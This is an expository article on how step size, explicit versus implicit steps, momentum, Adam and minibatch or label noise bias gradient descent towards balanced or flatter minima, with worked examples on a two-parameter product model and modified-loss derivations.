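# How the step size and the shape of the loss near zero bias gradient descent and SGD

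## How does gradient descent differ from gradient flow?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is the search for parameter values at which the function's outputs match a set of known examples. The training loss measures the mismatch. For N examples, each consisting of an input and a target, it is the average

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(g(θ, inputᵢ), targetᵢ),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, g is the network's output, and ℓ is the penalty on a single example, for instance half the squared difference between output and target.

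Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeated correction. The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the partial derivatives of L and points in the direction of steepest increase, so each update moves the opposite way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ).

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. The full gradient takes a lot of computation on a large data set, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples, and uses the gradient of the average loss over that sample.

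Gradient flow replaces the sequence of steps with a continuous path that solves the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Gradient descent becomes gradient flow as the step size η shrinks to zero. Theorists prove many of their results for the flow because it is often easier to analyse, as Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. A computer can run only the discrete version. Gradient descent is the Euler discretisation of the flow, a term *Compressive Sensing* (2026) also uses. It computes the direction once, moves in a straight line for a time η, and then computes the direction again.

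Whether the difference matters depends on how many solutions there are. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples, and their training loss is typically zero on a continuum of parameter settings called the zero-loss set. The training loss averages a non-negative penalty over the examples, so it is zero only where the model fits every example exactly. Such a point is called an interpolating minimum. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that, for a network with smooth activations, n parameters and d data points, the zero-loss set is generically a smooth manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue) of dimension n − d, unless it is empty. The training loss is the same everywhere on this set, so the algorithm and its starting point determine which solution training reaches. An algorithm's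 preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well is called its implicit bias.

In linear regression, the step size doesn't affect which solution training reaches. Vardi notes that gradient flow converges to the solution nearest its starting point, and that this result carries over to gradient descent. The step size can affect the solution only if the output is nonlinear in the parameters, and multiplying two parameters together is enough.

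### The stability threshold

One difference between the two procedures shows up on a single parabola. Take the loss λu²/2, where u is the distance from the minimum (with its sign) and λ > 0 is the second derivative. The gradient is λu, so one step of gradient descent gives

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − ηλuₖ = (1 − ηλ)uₖ.

Every step multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, the error shrinks without changing sign. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the error changes sign at each step but still shrinks. At ηλ = 2, the iterates alternate between u and −u forever, and above 2 they alternate in sign and grow. Gradient flow on the same parabola does not have this instability, because its solution, u(t) = u(0)e^(−λt), decays however large λ is.

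With many parameters, the Hessian takes the place of λ. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. On a quadratic loss, the error along each eigenvector follows the one-dimensional rule independently of the others, so gradient descent diverges if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, exceeds the stability threshold 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is 22.2 and gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11 the threshold is 18.2, and the iterates diverge along the steep direction while converging along the shallow one.

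Near a minimum, any smooth loss is approximately quadratic, but a quadratic has the same Hessian everywhere. The factor 1 − ηλ therefore stays constant during the run, and the error along a curved direction can only decay or blow up, except in the borderline case λ = 2/η. In neural networks, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η while the loss kept falling over long stretches. No fixed quadratic can behave like that. The Hessian has to change as the parameters move, and this change depends on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss, which determine whether an oscillation above the threshold settles down.

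### A loss with a curve of solutions

The smallest model that shows the effect has two parameters. It is a network with one hidden linear neuron, input weight x and output weight y, trained on one example whose input and target both equal 1. The output is xy and the loss is

L(x, y) = (1 − xy)²/2.

Its zero-loss set is the hyperbola xy = 1, a one-dimensional curve, which matches the n − d count for two parameters and one example. The gradient is ((xy − 1)y, (xy − 1)x), which vanishes on the curve and at the origin, a saddle point where the loss is 1/2. The Hessian has y² and x² on the diagonal and 2xy − 1 off the diagonal. On the curve, the off-diagonal entries equal 1, so the determinant is x²y² − 1 = 0 and the trace is x² + y². The eigenvalues are therefore 0, for motion along the curve, and x² + y², for motion across it. The larger eigenvalue, x² + y², is the sharpness at a minimum.

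Since (x − y)² ≥ 0, the sharpness x² + y² is at least 2xy = 2, with equality only when x = y. The flattest minima are thus the balanced points x = y = 1 and x = y = −1. Sharpness has no upper limit. For example, (10, 0.1) is also a minimum, with sharpness just over 100. All these minima compute the same function, so in this model their sharpness depends only on how the product xy = 1 is split between the two weights. The same happens in larger networks. Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima*, recall a theorem that rescaling the weights of a network with rectified units can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs.

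Under gradient descent, the curve of minima attracts nearby points only where the sharpness, x² + y², is below 2/η. Because x² + y² is never below 2 on the curve, this requires η < 1. Gonon, Mușat, Maass Martinez and Boumal (2026), in *a phase portrait of gradient descent on a 1-hidden linear neuron*, ran gradient descent from a grid of starting points and saw convergence to the curve disappear between η = 0.95 and η = 1.05, consistent with the predicted limit of 1.

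### The imbalance

The imbalance x² − y² gives the position of a minimum along the hyperbola and is zero at the balanced points. Since (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4x²y², the sharpness at a minimum is the square root of (x² − y²)² + 4. Minima with smaller absolute imbalance are therefore flatter.

Gradient flow never changes the imbalance. The proof works for any differentiable loss l(xy) of the product, with l′ for the derivative of l. The flow obeys dx/dt = −l′(xy)y and dy/dt = −l′(xy)x, hence

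d(x² − y²)/dt = 2x·dx/dt − 2y·dy/dt = −2l′(xy)xy + 2l′(xy)xy = 0.

If gradient flow reaches the zero-loss curve, it has the same imbalance there as it had at the start. In this model it therefore has no tendency towards flat minima, and a large initial imbalance leads to a sharp minimum.

Now take one step of gradient descent and write g for l′(xy). The new parameters are x − ηgy and y − ηgx. Squaring and subtracting gives

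(x − ηgy)² − (y − ηgx)² = x² − y² − 2ηgxy + 2ηgxy + η²g²(y² − x²) = (1 − η²g²)(x² − y²).

One step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²l′(xy)², an identity that Gan (2026) uses for general l in *Product-Stability*. The terms proportional to η cancel, as they do in the flow, leaving a term of order η² that comes entirely from the length of the step. The imbalance shrinks in absolute value when 0 < η|l′| < √2, and it also keeps its sign when η|l′| < 1.

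Beneventano and Woodworth (2025) explain the difference geometrically in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*. Gradient flow follows a hyperbola on which the imbalance x² − y² is constant, and this path bends away from the origin. Each gradient descent step instead moves along the tangent, which lies on the side of the hyperbola nearer the diagonal x = y, so the step slightly reduces the imbalance.

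For example, suppose gradient descent starts at (x, y) = (2, 0.25) with η = 0.1 and the loss (1 − xy)²/2, for which l′(xy) = xy − 1. The product xy is 0.5, so l′ = −0.5. One step moves x to 2 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 2.0125 and y to 0.25 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35, and the loss falls from 0.125 to 0.0437. The imbalance x² − y² falls from 4 − 0.0625 = 3.9375 to 4.0502 − 0.1225 = 3.9277, which equals 3.9375 × 0.9975, consistent with the identity.

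The first step reduces the imbalance only slightly, but it accounts for roughly two thirds of the total reduction. If gradient descent continues to convergence, the imbalance ends at about 3.9225. The final sharpness is about 4.403, compared with 4.416 for gradient flow from the same point.

Larger networks have conserved quantities of the same kind. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that under SGD the expected drift of such a quantity is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes, if the gradients stay bounded on average. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images for 50 steps, using ten random seeds at each of several step sizes between 0.001 and 0.005. They tracked the difference between the squared norms of consecutive layers, and its drift grew in proportion to the square of the step size,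 as the bound suggests.

The bound limits the size of the drift but not its direction. The imbalance shrinks when the model is a product of two numbers, but this can fail in slightly richer models. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) lets x be a vector fitted to several targets while y stays a single number. The identity then gains a second term, also of order η², which is positive whenever the vector of errors is not parallel to x and can increase the imbalance.

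### Where the runs end

In a follow-up experiment, Gonon, Mușat, Maass Martinez and Boumal (2026), in *minimal sharpness and l2 norm at stable learning rates*, examined where on the curve gradient descent stops. They took a uniform grid of 141 × 141 starting points, kept those inside the disk x² + y² ≤ 9, and ran gradient descent from each at a range of step sizes. For every run that converged, they recorded the final value of x² + y². The median stayed near 2, the smallest possible sharpness, at all the stable step sizes they tried. The medians also stayed near 2 when they replaced the disk with a square, a diamond or a ring.

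They also counted the runs that spent time near the stability threshold. A run counted if the median distance of η(x² + y²) from 2 was under 0.1 late in the run, after |xy − 1| had dropped below 1% of its initial value. Almost no run met this criterion for η < 0.9, and almost all did as η approached 1.

Gradient flow gives a baseline for judging how much of this is bias, because it conserves the imbalance, which fixes where each start would end. For points spread evenly over the same disk, the median final sharpness under the flow is about 3.1, since many of the starts are not very lopsided. Finite steps therefore have to explain a drop from about 3.1 to about 2. At very small η they cannot produce that drop, because gradient descent then tracks the flow, and Gonon, Mușat and colleagues do report a weaker preference for balance at small step sizes. At η = 0.9, a run can settle only where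 the sharpness is below 2.22, so the stability threshold nearly forces an endpoint near 2. The runs at η = 0.5 are better evidence of bias, because they still gather near the low end even though every sharpness up to 4 is stable.

The number of runs counted as being at the edge follows largely from arithmetic. At a balanced minimum, η(x² + y²) equals 2η, which is within 0.1 of 2 once η exceeds 0.95. At those step sizes, runs that go to the flattest minima will be counted whether or not anything holds them at the edge.

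A median over converged runs also leaves out the runs that diverged. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the exact condition for convergence from almost every starting point. For this loss, with η < 1, it reduces to x² + y² − ηxy < 4/η − η, the inside of an ellipse. The whole disk of starting points satisfies this condition for η up to about 0.36, but only about 38% of the disk does as η approaches 1. Near the boundary of the ellipse, the outcome is chaotic. Starting points in an arbitrarily small patch can end at minima with any sharpness from 2 up to 2/η, and Liang and Montúfar conclude that gradient descent has no simple bias towards balance or flatness at such step sizes. The concentration near 2 describes typical starts well inside the ellipse and is a poor guide to runs that only just converge.

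### What the total depends on

Applying the identity at every step turns the final imbalance into a product. It equals the initial imbalance times all the factors 1 − η²l′(xy)² along the run, or approximately, when each ηl′ is small,

initial imbalance × exp(−η² Σₖ l′(xₖyₖ)²).

How far gradient descent departs from gradient flow therefore depends on how large l′ stays as the loss approaches zero, and for how many steps.

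With the squared loss, l′ is the error xy − 1, which approaches zero as the model fits its example. Movement along the curve scales with the square of the error, so it fades faster than movement towards the curve, which scales with the error. Caporali and colleagues find that, for a broad class of losses that are quadratic near their minima, getting closer to the zero-loss set likewise lowers the loss but slows the drift towards flatter points.

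The number of steps matters just as much. Beneventano and Woodworth show that if the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, the sum of squared errors grows only like 1/η as the step size η falls. The exponent is then proportional to η, a dependence that Hofmann also derives for this loss. A modified loss can describe an effect this modest. A run that converges slowly, or that keeps jumping across the curve, adds many more sizeable terms to the sum and can end much closer to balance.

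## What bias does a small step size add to gradient descent?

Gradient flow on the original loss conserves the imbalance x² − y², but gradient descent does not, so its iterates do not stay on a path of that flow. Backward error analysis is a method for finding a flow that follows them more closely. Numerical analysts use it to study computed solutions of differential equations. They keep the computed points and look for a slightly altered equation whose solution passes through those points exactly, or nearly so.

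*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) gives an example in which the altered equation has a closed form. Advancing the equation dx/dt = kx in steps of length 1 gives the rule xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + kxₜ. The resulting points, (1 + k)ᵗx₀, lie on the solution of dx/dt = x ln(1 + k). For k = −0.1, the new rate is −0.1054, so the flow through the points decays slightly faster than the original.

### The modified loss

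A general loss has no such closed form, but the flow can still be built up in powers of the step size η. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, did this for gradient descent. Write the unknown flow as dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) + ηv(θ), where v is the correction to find. By Taylor's theorem, after time η its solution has reached

θ(η) = θ + ηθ′ + (η²/2)θ″ + O(η³),

where O(η³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η³. The first derivative θ′ is −∇L + ηv. Differentiating once more along the path gives θ″ = H∇L plus terms of order η, where H is the Hessian. Substituting both,

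θ(η) = θ − η∇L + η²(v + ½H∇L) + O(η³).

One step of gradient descent gives θ − η∇L and nothing more. The two agree to order η² if v = −½H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this correction equals −¼∇‖∇L‖², and the corrected flow is the gradient flow of the modified loss

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖².

The extra term penalizes places where the loss is steep. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this penalty as cancelling the displacement of gradient flow relative to a straight step. That displacement is (η²/2)H∇L, and it arises because gradient flow keeps updating its direction during the time η.

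After one step, gradient descent differs from the original flow by O(η²) and from the modified flow by O(η³). Covering a fixed time T takes T/η steps, so the errors accumulate to O(η) for the original flow and O(η²) for the modified flow. *Implicit Bias of the JKO Scheme* (Halmos and Hanin, 2025) states the accumulated bound for the modified flow as a known theorem. The constant in this bound depends on T, so the bound gives no guarantee for effects that take a time of order 1/η or longer to build up.

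The penalty appears only when we compare gradient descent with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the penalty's known coefficient to calibrate a method for inferring hidden penalties from training runs. The test has to compare each step with the displacement of gradient flow, because the step is exactly −η∇L and comparing it with −η∇L would leave no residual.

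The sign of the penalty depends on where the gradient is evaluated. Halmos and Hanin also consider implicit, or backward, Euler steps, which use the gradient at the end of the step: θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ₊₁). The modified loss is then L − (η/4)‖∇L‖². In the product model, an implicit step divides the imbalance by 1 − η²l′(xy)², with l′ taken at the new point, so short implicit steps increase the imbalance. Gradient descent's bias toward balanced solutions therefore comes from its explicit steps, which use the gradient at the start of the step, and not from finite step size alone.

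### The penalty near zero loss

Suppose there is a single training example with output f(θ) and target c, and the loss is L = (f − c)²/2. Then ∇L = (f − c)∇f, so ‖∇L‖² = (f − c)²‖∇f‖² = 2L‖∇f‖². The penalty becomes (η/2)L‖∇f‖², and

L̃ = L(1 + (η/2)‖∇f‖²).

The bracket is never below 1, so the modified loss is zero exactly where the original loss is zero. It therefore has the same value at every point of the zero-loss set, however much ‖∇f‖² varies among them. With more examples, the squared gradient norm is a sum of products of errors on pairs of examples, weighted by the inner products of the corresponding output gradients, so it also vanishes when the model fits every example. Barrett and Dherin prove that, for any non-negative loss, L and L̃ have the same zeros and every local minimum of L is also a local minimum of L̃.

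The penalty can therefore affect gradient descent only before the iterates reach zero loss. It changes their path and which zero-loss point they reach, but once they are there, ∇L and the gradient of the penalty are both zero, so the iterates stop moving. This means that full-batch gradient descent with a small step size does not keep moving towards flatter solutions after it has fitted the data, although a phrase such as "gradient descent prefers flat minima" is easily misread as saying that it does.

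For the product model f = xy, ‖∇f‖² is x² + y², and Barrett and Dherin write out the modified flow. In the notation used here, for θ = (x, y),

dθ/dt = −(1 + (η/2)(x² + y²))∇L − ηLθ.

The first term points along the original gradient and changes only the speed, so it conserves the imbalance. The second term pulls both parameters towards the origin. It has the form of weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step, but its strength is ηL, so it goes to zero as the loss does. The second term causes all of the drift towards balance in the modified flow.

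Barrett and Dherin also looked for the penalty's effect in larger networks, training five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. Squared gradients were smaller at larger step sizes. But squared gradients also shrink as a network fits its data better, so Barrett and Dherin also tracked the ratio of squared gradient to loss. This ratio was also smaller at larger step sizes, whether they compared runs after equal numbers of steps or after equal amounts of time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by η.

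This is consistent with the modified loss, but other explanations also fit. For a squared loss on one example, the ratio is 2‖∇f‖², which is twice the sharpness at a minimum. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness hovers near 2/η, which would produce the same ordering for a different reason. The runs behind the ratio curves also used minibatches of 32 examples, which add their own bias.

### How far the imbalance moves

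The size of the effect in the product model follows from the identity that one step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²l′(xy)². When ηl′ is small, each step lowers the logarithm of the absolute imbalance by about η²l′². The same step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖² = ηl′²(x² + y²). Dividing one by the other,

fall in log imbalance ≈ η × (fall in loss)/(x² + y²).

If x² + y² stays roughly constant, the falls in loss add up to the initial loss L₀, provided the run reaches zero loss. The total is then

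ηL₀/(x² + y²).

The derivative l′ has dropped out, so for small steps the total drift depends on how far the loss falls and hardly at all on the shape of l along the way, provided l reaches zero at a finite value of xy. A steeper loss gives more drift per step but needs fewer steps.

We can check this by iterating gradient descent from the earlier starting point (2, 0.25) with the loss (1 − xy)²/2. The initial loss L₀ is 0.125, and x² + y² starts at 4.0625.

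| Step size η | Estimate ηL₀/(x² + y²) | Actual fall in log imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000308 | 0.000307 |
| 0.1 | 0.00308 | 0.00381 |

The near-perfect match at η = 0.01 is partly luck. During the run x² + y² grows from 4.06 to 4.42, which makes the estimate about 2% too high, but the finite steps raise the actual drift by about 2%, so the two effects nearly cancel. At η = 0.1 the finite steps matter more. If the sharpness is a constant s, each step multiplies the error xy − 1 by 1 − ηs, and summing the geometric series gives the original estimate divided by 1 − ηs/2. With s near 4.25, this correction raises the estimate by 27%, which accounts for the discrepancy once the growth of x² + y² is included. As ηs approaches the stability threshold of 2, the divisor goes to zero and the drift can become large, but the estimate is then no longer accurate.

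The estimate fails in a different way when gradient descent starts far from the curve. In their two-parameter experiment, Barrett and Dherin set the target to 0.6 instead of 1, started at (2.8, 3.5), and compared gradient descent at η = 0.025 with the original and modified flows. Gradient descent stayed closer to the modified flow, and ended at a different point on the hyperbola of minima from the original flow. Iterating their set-up reduces the log of the absolute imbalance by 0.096, but the estimate with the initial x² + y² gives only 0.053. The estimate is too low because x² + y² drops from 20.1 to 4.2 along the way, so the same decrease in loss reduces the log imbalance more later in the run.

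The final sharpness in that run is about 4.18, compared with 4.57 for gradient flow. More than half of the change in imbalance happens in the first step, when the loss is 42. At η = 0.18, Barrett and Dherin saw the iterates jump back and forth over the curve before settling, and they note that the analysis no longer applies at that step size.

Like a larger step size, adding the penalty to the loss explicitly strengthens the effect. Barrett and Dherin did this with a coefficient 40 times the one implied by η = 0.025, then ran gradient descent on the new loss with very small steps. The path ended in the flattest part of the hyperbola. Even with this larger coefficient, the penalty is zero on the hyperbola, so it works by changing the path there.

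### Where the expansion fails

The modified loss keeps only the first correction in a series, and a quadratic loss shows how far that can be trusted. For L = λu²/2, gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − ηλ at each step. A flow that passes through the iterates must have the rate

log(1 − ηλ)/η = −λ − ηλ²/2 − η²λ³/3 − …

The first term is gradient flow, and the second comes from the penalty. The series converges only when ηλ is below 1. At ηλ = 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step, which no finite rate can reproduce. Above 1, the logarithm's argument is negative, so the logarithm is no longer a real number.

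When ηλ exceeds 1, successive iterates lie on opposite sides of the minimum. No real flow in one dimension can go from one to the next, because it would have to pass through the minimum, which is a stationary point, and a flow that reaches a stationary point stays there.

Adding more terms does not help. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, derived the next correction,

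−η²(⅓H²∇L + (1/12)∇Lᵀ(∇³L)∇L),

where ∇³L is the array of third derivatives. The resulting third-order flow has a one-step error of O(η⁴). On a quadratic the third derivatives vanish, and the factor by which each procedure multiplies u over one step is easy to compute:

| ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Modified loss | Third-order flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
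| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| 2.5 | −1.500 | 0.082 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

When ηλ is below 1, each correction brings the flow's factor closer to gradient descent's. Above 1, gradient descent's factor is negative, while the factors of all three flows stay positive and the corrections only move them closer to zero. In the last row, gradient descent diverges but all three flows converge. Rosca and colleagues point out that every truncation of the series converges on a quadratic with a minimum, whatever the step size, so none captures the stability threshold λ = 2/η, above which gradient descent diverges.

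In the product model, the sharpness at a minimum is at least 2, so ηλ < 1 can hold at a minimum only if η < 0.5. Gradient descent can settle on the curve for any η below 1. For step sizes between 0.5 and 1, it therefore has stable minima where the modified loss cannot be used to predict its behaviour.

The full series can converge on quadratics, but for general losses it usually diverges at every step size. It is useful only because its first few terms are accurate when η is small. Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem that gives a range of step sizes within which some truncation of the series stays exponentially close to gradient descent. They could not calculate this range for practical networks, or say at which step sizes the first correction alone is enough.

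Rosca and colleagues recovered the missing behaviour by allowing complex numbers. They summed the terms at every order of the expansion that contain only the gradient and the Hessian, and called the result the principal flow. It multiplies the component of the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ, by log(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ). For ηλ > 1 the logarithm equals log(ηλ − 1) + iπ. The imaginary part turns the solution through half a circle per step, which reproduces the alternating signs. The real part is negative for ηλ < 2 and positive for ηλ > 2, so the solution shrinks below the stability threshold ηλ = 2 and grows above it. On quadratics the principal flow matches gradient descent exactly.

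However, the principal flow is not in general the gradient flow of any real-valued loss, so above ηλ = 1 one can no longer describe the bias as a penalty added to L. In a small regression network, Rosca and colleagues found that the principal flow tracked the parameters better than the other flows over a few steps, but accumulated error over longer runs when the sharpness exceeded 2/η. They suspect this happens because the flow's parameters become complex while those of gradient descent stay real.

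The principal flow also leaves out most effects of the third and higher derivatives, which determine whether oscillations settle down when the sharpness is above 2/η. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, the principal flow stopped following gradient descent when the sharpness was far above 2/η. Adding back the third-derivative term made the flow roughly follow the iterates again.

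Regis and Chewi avoid complex numbers with Rod Flow, which tracks the midpoint of two successive iterates and the outer product of their half-difference with itself. Both can change slowly even when the iterates alternate, because changing the sign of the half-difference doesn't change this outer product. Regis and Chewi apply backward error analysis only to the midpoint, and their equations contain the threshold 2/η.

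### Momentum and Adam

Most optimisers used in practice also use earlier gradients. Gradient descent with momentum moves along a weighted sum of past gradients, whose weights shrink by a factor β < 1 with each step back in time. In *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) replaced all the past gradients with the current one and showed that the correction this requires is a further penalty on ‖∇L‖². This penalty and the one from the finite step add up to (1 + β)/(1 − β) times the penalty for plain gradient descent at the effective step size η/(1 − β). For the common choice β = 0.9, that factor is 19.

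Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, also keeps a running average of squared gradients, with decay rate ρ, and divides each component of the averaged gradient by the square root of that average. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the corresponding flow for full-batch training. After the first steps, its correction to component j of the gradient is

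(η/2) [ (1+β)/(1−β) − (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) · gⱼ²/(gⱼ² + ε) ] ∂ⱼN,

where gⱼ is the j-th component of ∇L and N = Σᵢ√(gᵢ² + ε) is close to the sum of the absolute gradient components when ε is small.

Adam's correction penalises large gradients when the bracket is positive and works against reducing them when it is negative. While the squared gradients are much larger than ε, the bracket is positive only if β exceeds ρ. The usual defaults, β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, then give 19 − 1999 = −1980, so the correction normally has the opposite sign to that of gradient descent. The bracket also turns positive once the gradients are small enough, which with these defaults means |gⱼ| below about a tenth of √ε. So close to zero loss, Adam's correction becomes a penalty on the squared gradient norm, as in gradient descent with momentum, and it vanishes on the zero-loss set in the same way.

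Cattaneo and colleagues tested the signs on a product model with the loss (3/2 − 2xy)²/2. Raising the step size moved Adam's path towards smaller gradients when β was well above ρ, and towards larger gradients when ρ was above β. They also trained ResNet-50, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. Raising ρ increased N, and raising β reduced it.

These trends fit the formula, but the experiments favoured settings in which β and ρ are not too far apart, because the loss otherwise tends to have large spikes that a smooth flow is unlikely to follow. The error bound also weakens as ε shrinks, since its constant grows without limit. Minibatch noise can also reverse the dependence on ρ. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) find that with small batches, a larger ρ can offset the bias towards sharp regions instead of strengthening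 it.

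## What does minibatch noise add, and what is left of it at zero loss?

Full-batch gradient descent with small steps follows the gradient flow of L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². SGD draws a new minibatch for every step, and the scatter of the minibatch gradients around ∇L adds a second penalty to this modified loss. If the model can fit every example, both penalties disappear at zero loss, and plain SGD can stop there. If something prevents the gradients of individual examples from vanishing, SGD keeps moving along the zero-loss set long after it has fitted the data.

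### The modified loss of SGD

Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived the modified loss for SGD as most people run it in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). They divide the N examples into m = N/B minibatches of size B, and SGD uses each minibatch once per epoch (one pass through the data). Lₖ is the loss on minibatch k and Hₖ is its Hessian, so L is the mean of the Lₖ.

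Now expand the m steps of an epoch around the starting point θ₀. To first order they add up to −mη∇L, exactly like one full-batch step of length mη. At second order, each step's gradient changes because the earlier steps have already moved the parameters. This contributes

η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ⱼ₎ Hⱼ∇Lₖ,

which depends on the order of the minibatches. Every order has a reverse, in which each pair of minibatches appears the other way round. The average over all orders is therefore half the sum over all pairs with j ≠ k:

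(η²/2) (m²H∇L − Σⱼ Hⱼ∇Lⱼ).

Gradient flow on L, run for the same time mη, has the second-order term (η²/2)m²H∇L. The average SGD run lacks the pairs in which a minibatch meets itself, because SGD uses each minibatch for a single straight step. The difference is −(η²/2) Σⱼ Hⱼ∇Lⱼ, which equals −(η²/4)∇Σⱼ‖∇Lⱼ‖². Gradient flow produces the same displacement over time mη if we add a penalty to the loss:

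L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) · (1/m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(θ)‖².

The penalty is η/4 times the mean squared norm of the minibatch gradients. A mean of squares is the square of the mean plus the variance, so it splits into

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖².

The first part is the full-batch penalty. The second penalises places where the minibatches disagree about the gradient. Averaged over random ways of dividing the data into minibatches, it equals

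(N − B)/(N − 1) · ηΓ/(4B),

where Γ is the mean squared distance between a single example's gradient and ∇L. It vanishes when B = N, and for small minibatches it is proportional to η/B.

The derivation describes only the average over minibatch orders, and individual runs scatter around this average by an amount that is also of order η². Smith and colleagues point out that running a second epoch with the minibatches in reverse order removes the scatter at order η². The expansion also requires mη to be small, because its error after one epoch is of order (mη)³. They call this assumption an extreme approximation.

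The paper's experiments used a small Wide-ResNet, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 32. The data set has 50,000 training images, so m is about 1,560. At the step size that gave the best test accuracy, 2⁻⁶, mη is about 24, which is far too large for the derivation to guarantee the coefficient η/4. Larger step sizes still left a smaller mean squared minibatch gradient at the end of training, which is the direction the formula predicts.

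### Why the variance penalty vanishes at interpolation

For the squared loss, the loss on example i is eᵢ²/2, where the error eᵢ is the output fᵢ minus the target, and its gradient is eᵢ∇fᵢ. At an interpolating minimum every eᵢ is zero, so every example's gradient and every minibatch gradient is zero, and both parts of the penalty vanish. Smith and colleagues note that L and L̃ then have the same global minima.

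SGD without added noise can stop at any interpolating minimum, because no minibatch moves it once it is exactly there. Whether the minimum is stable, meaning that SGD returns to it after a small disturbance, depends on the curvature of the individual minibatch losses.

When a model cannot fit all its examples, the per-example gradients at a minimum of L average to zero but are not all zero, so the variance penalty remains. Such a minimum need not be a local minimum of L̃.

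The product model shows how minibatch noise can strengthen the drift towards balance without prolonging it. With one example there is no minibatch noise, so take two, with inputs 0 and √2 and targets equal to the inputs. The output is xy times the input, and the average loss is still (1 − xy)²/2. SGD with B = 1 draws one of the two examples at each step. The derivative of the loss with respect to xy is then either 0 or 2(xy − 1), and the earlier identity says that a step multiplies the imbalance x² − y² by 1 − η² times the square of this derivative. On average the factor is

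1 − 2η²(xy − 1)²,

compared with 1 − η²(xy − 1)² for full-batch gradient descent. Minibatch noise doubles the drift at any given error. But the drift still scales with the square of the error and ends when the error does. Starting from (2, 0.25) with η = 0.01, the logarithm of the imbalance falls by about 0.0006 in total instead of 0.0003.

### Label noise on the zero-loss set

Label noise prevents the gradients from vanishing. It adds a fresh random error ε, with mean zero and variance σ², to each target in the minibatch at every step. Theorists use it to study SGD near zero loss, but it also resembles training on a constant stream of new data whose targets are partly unpredictable. The zero-loss set now means the parameters that fit the clean targets.

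On that set, example i has the gradient −εᵢ∇fᵢ. The errors are independent, so when we average over a minibatch of size B the cross terms drop out, and the mean squared norm of the minibatch gradient is

(σ²/B) · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖².

The Hessian of the squared loss at an interpolating minimum is the mean of the matrices ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, and its trace is the mean of ‖∇fᵢ‖². The penalty is therefore

(ησ²/4B) tr H.

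The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues of the Hessian, whereas the sharpness is only the largest. The penalty now varies across the zero-loss set and is lower where the trace is lower.

This argument has a gap because the derivation for shuffled epochs assumed that SGD sees every example once per epoch, whereas SGD sees each freshly noised example only once. Arditi and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to apply the full-batch correction to each minibatch separately and average the results. This is a heuristic, so it needs checking.

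In the product model we can check it directly. On the curve xy = 1 the trace of the Hessian equals the sharpness, x² + y², so the penalty is (ησ²/4B)(x² + y²) and pushes towards balance. Suppose each minibatch contains B copies of the single example with independent errors, whose mean is ε̄. One step of SGD multiplies the imbalance by exactly

1 − η²(xy − 1 − ε̄)².

Near the curve, xy − 1 is small, but ε̄² averages σ²/B however well the model fits the clean target. Each step therefore multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − η²σ²/B on average, and k steps multiply it by about exp(−kη²σ²/B). Gradient flow on the penalty gives the same rate.

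With full-batch gradient descent, the squared errors add up to a finite total, so the imbalance stops at some non-zero value. Label noise makes the sum grow without limit, which drives the imbalance to zero.

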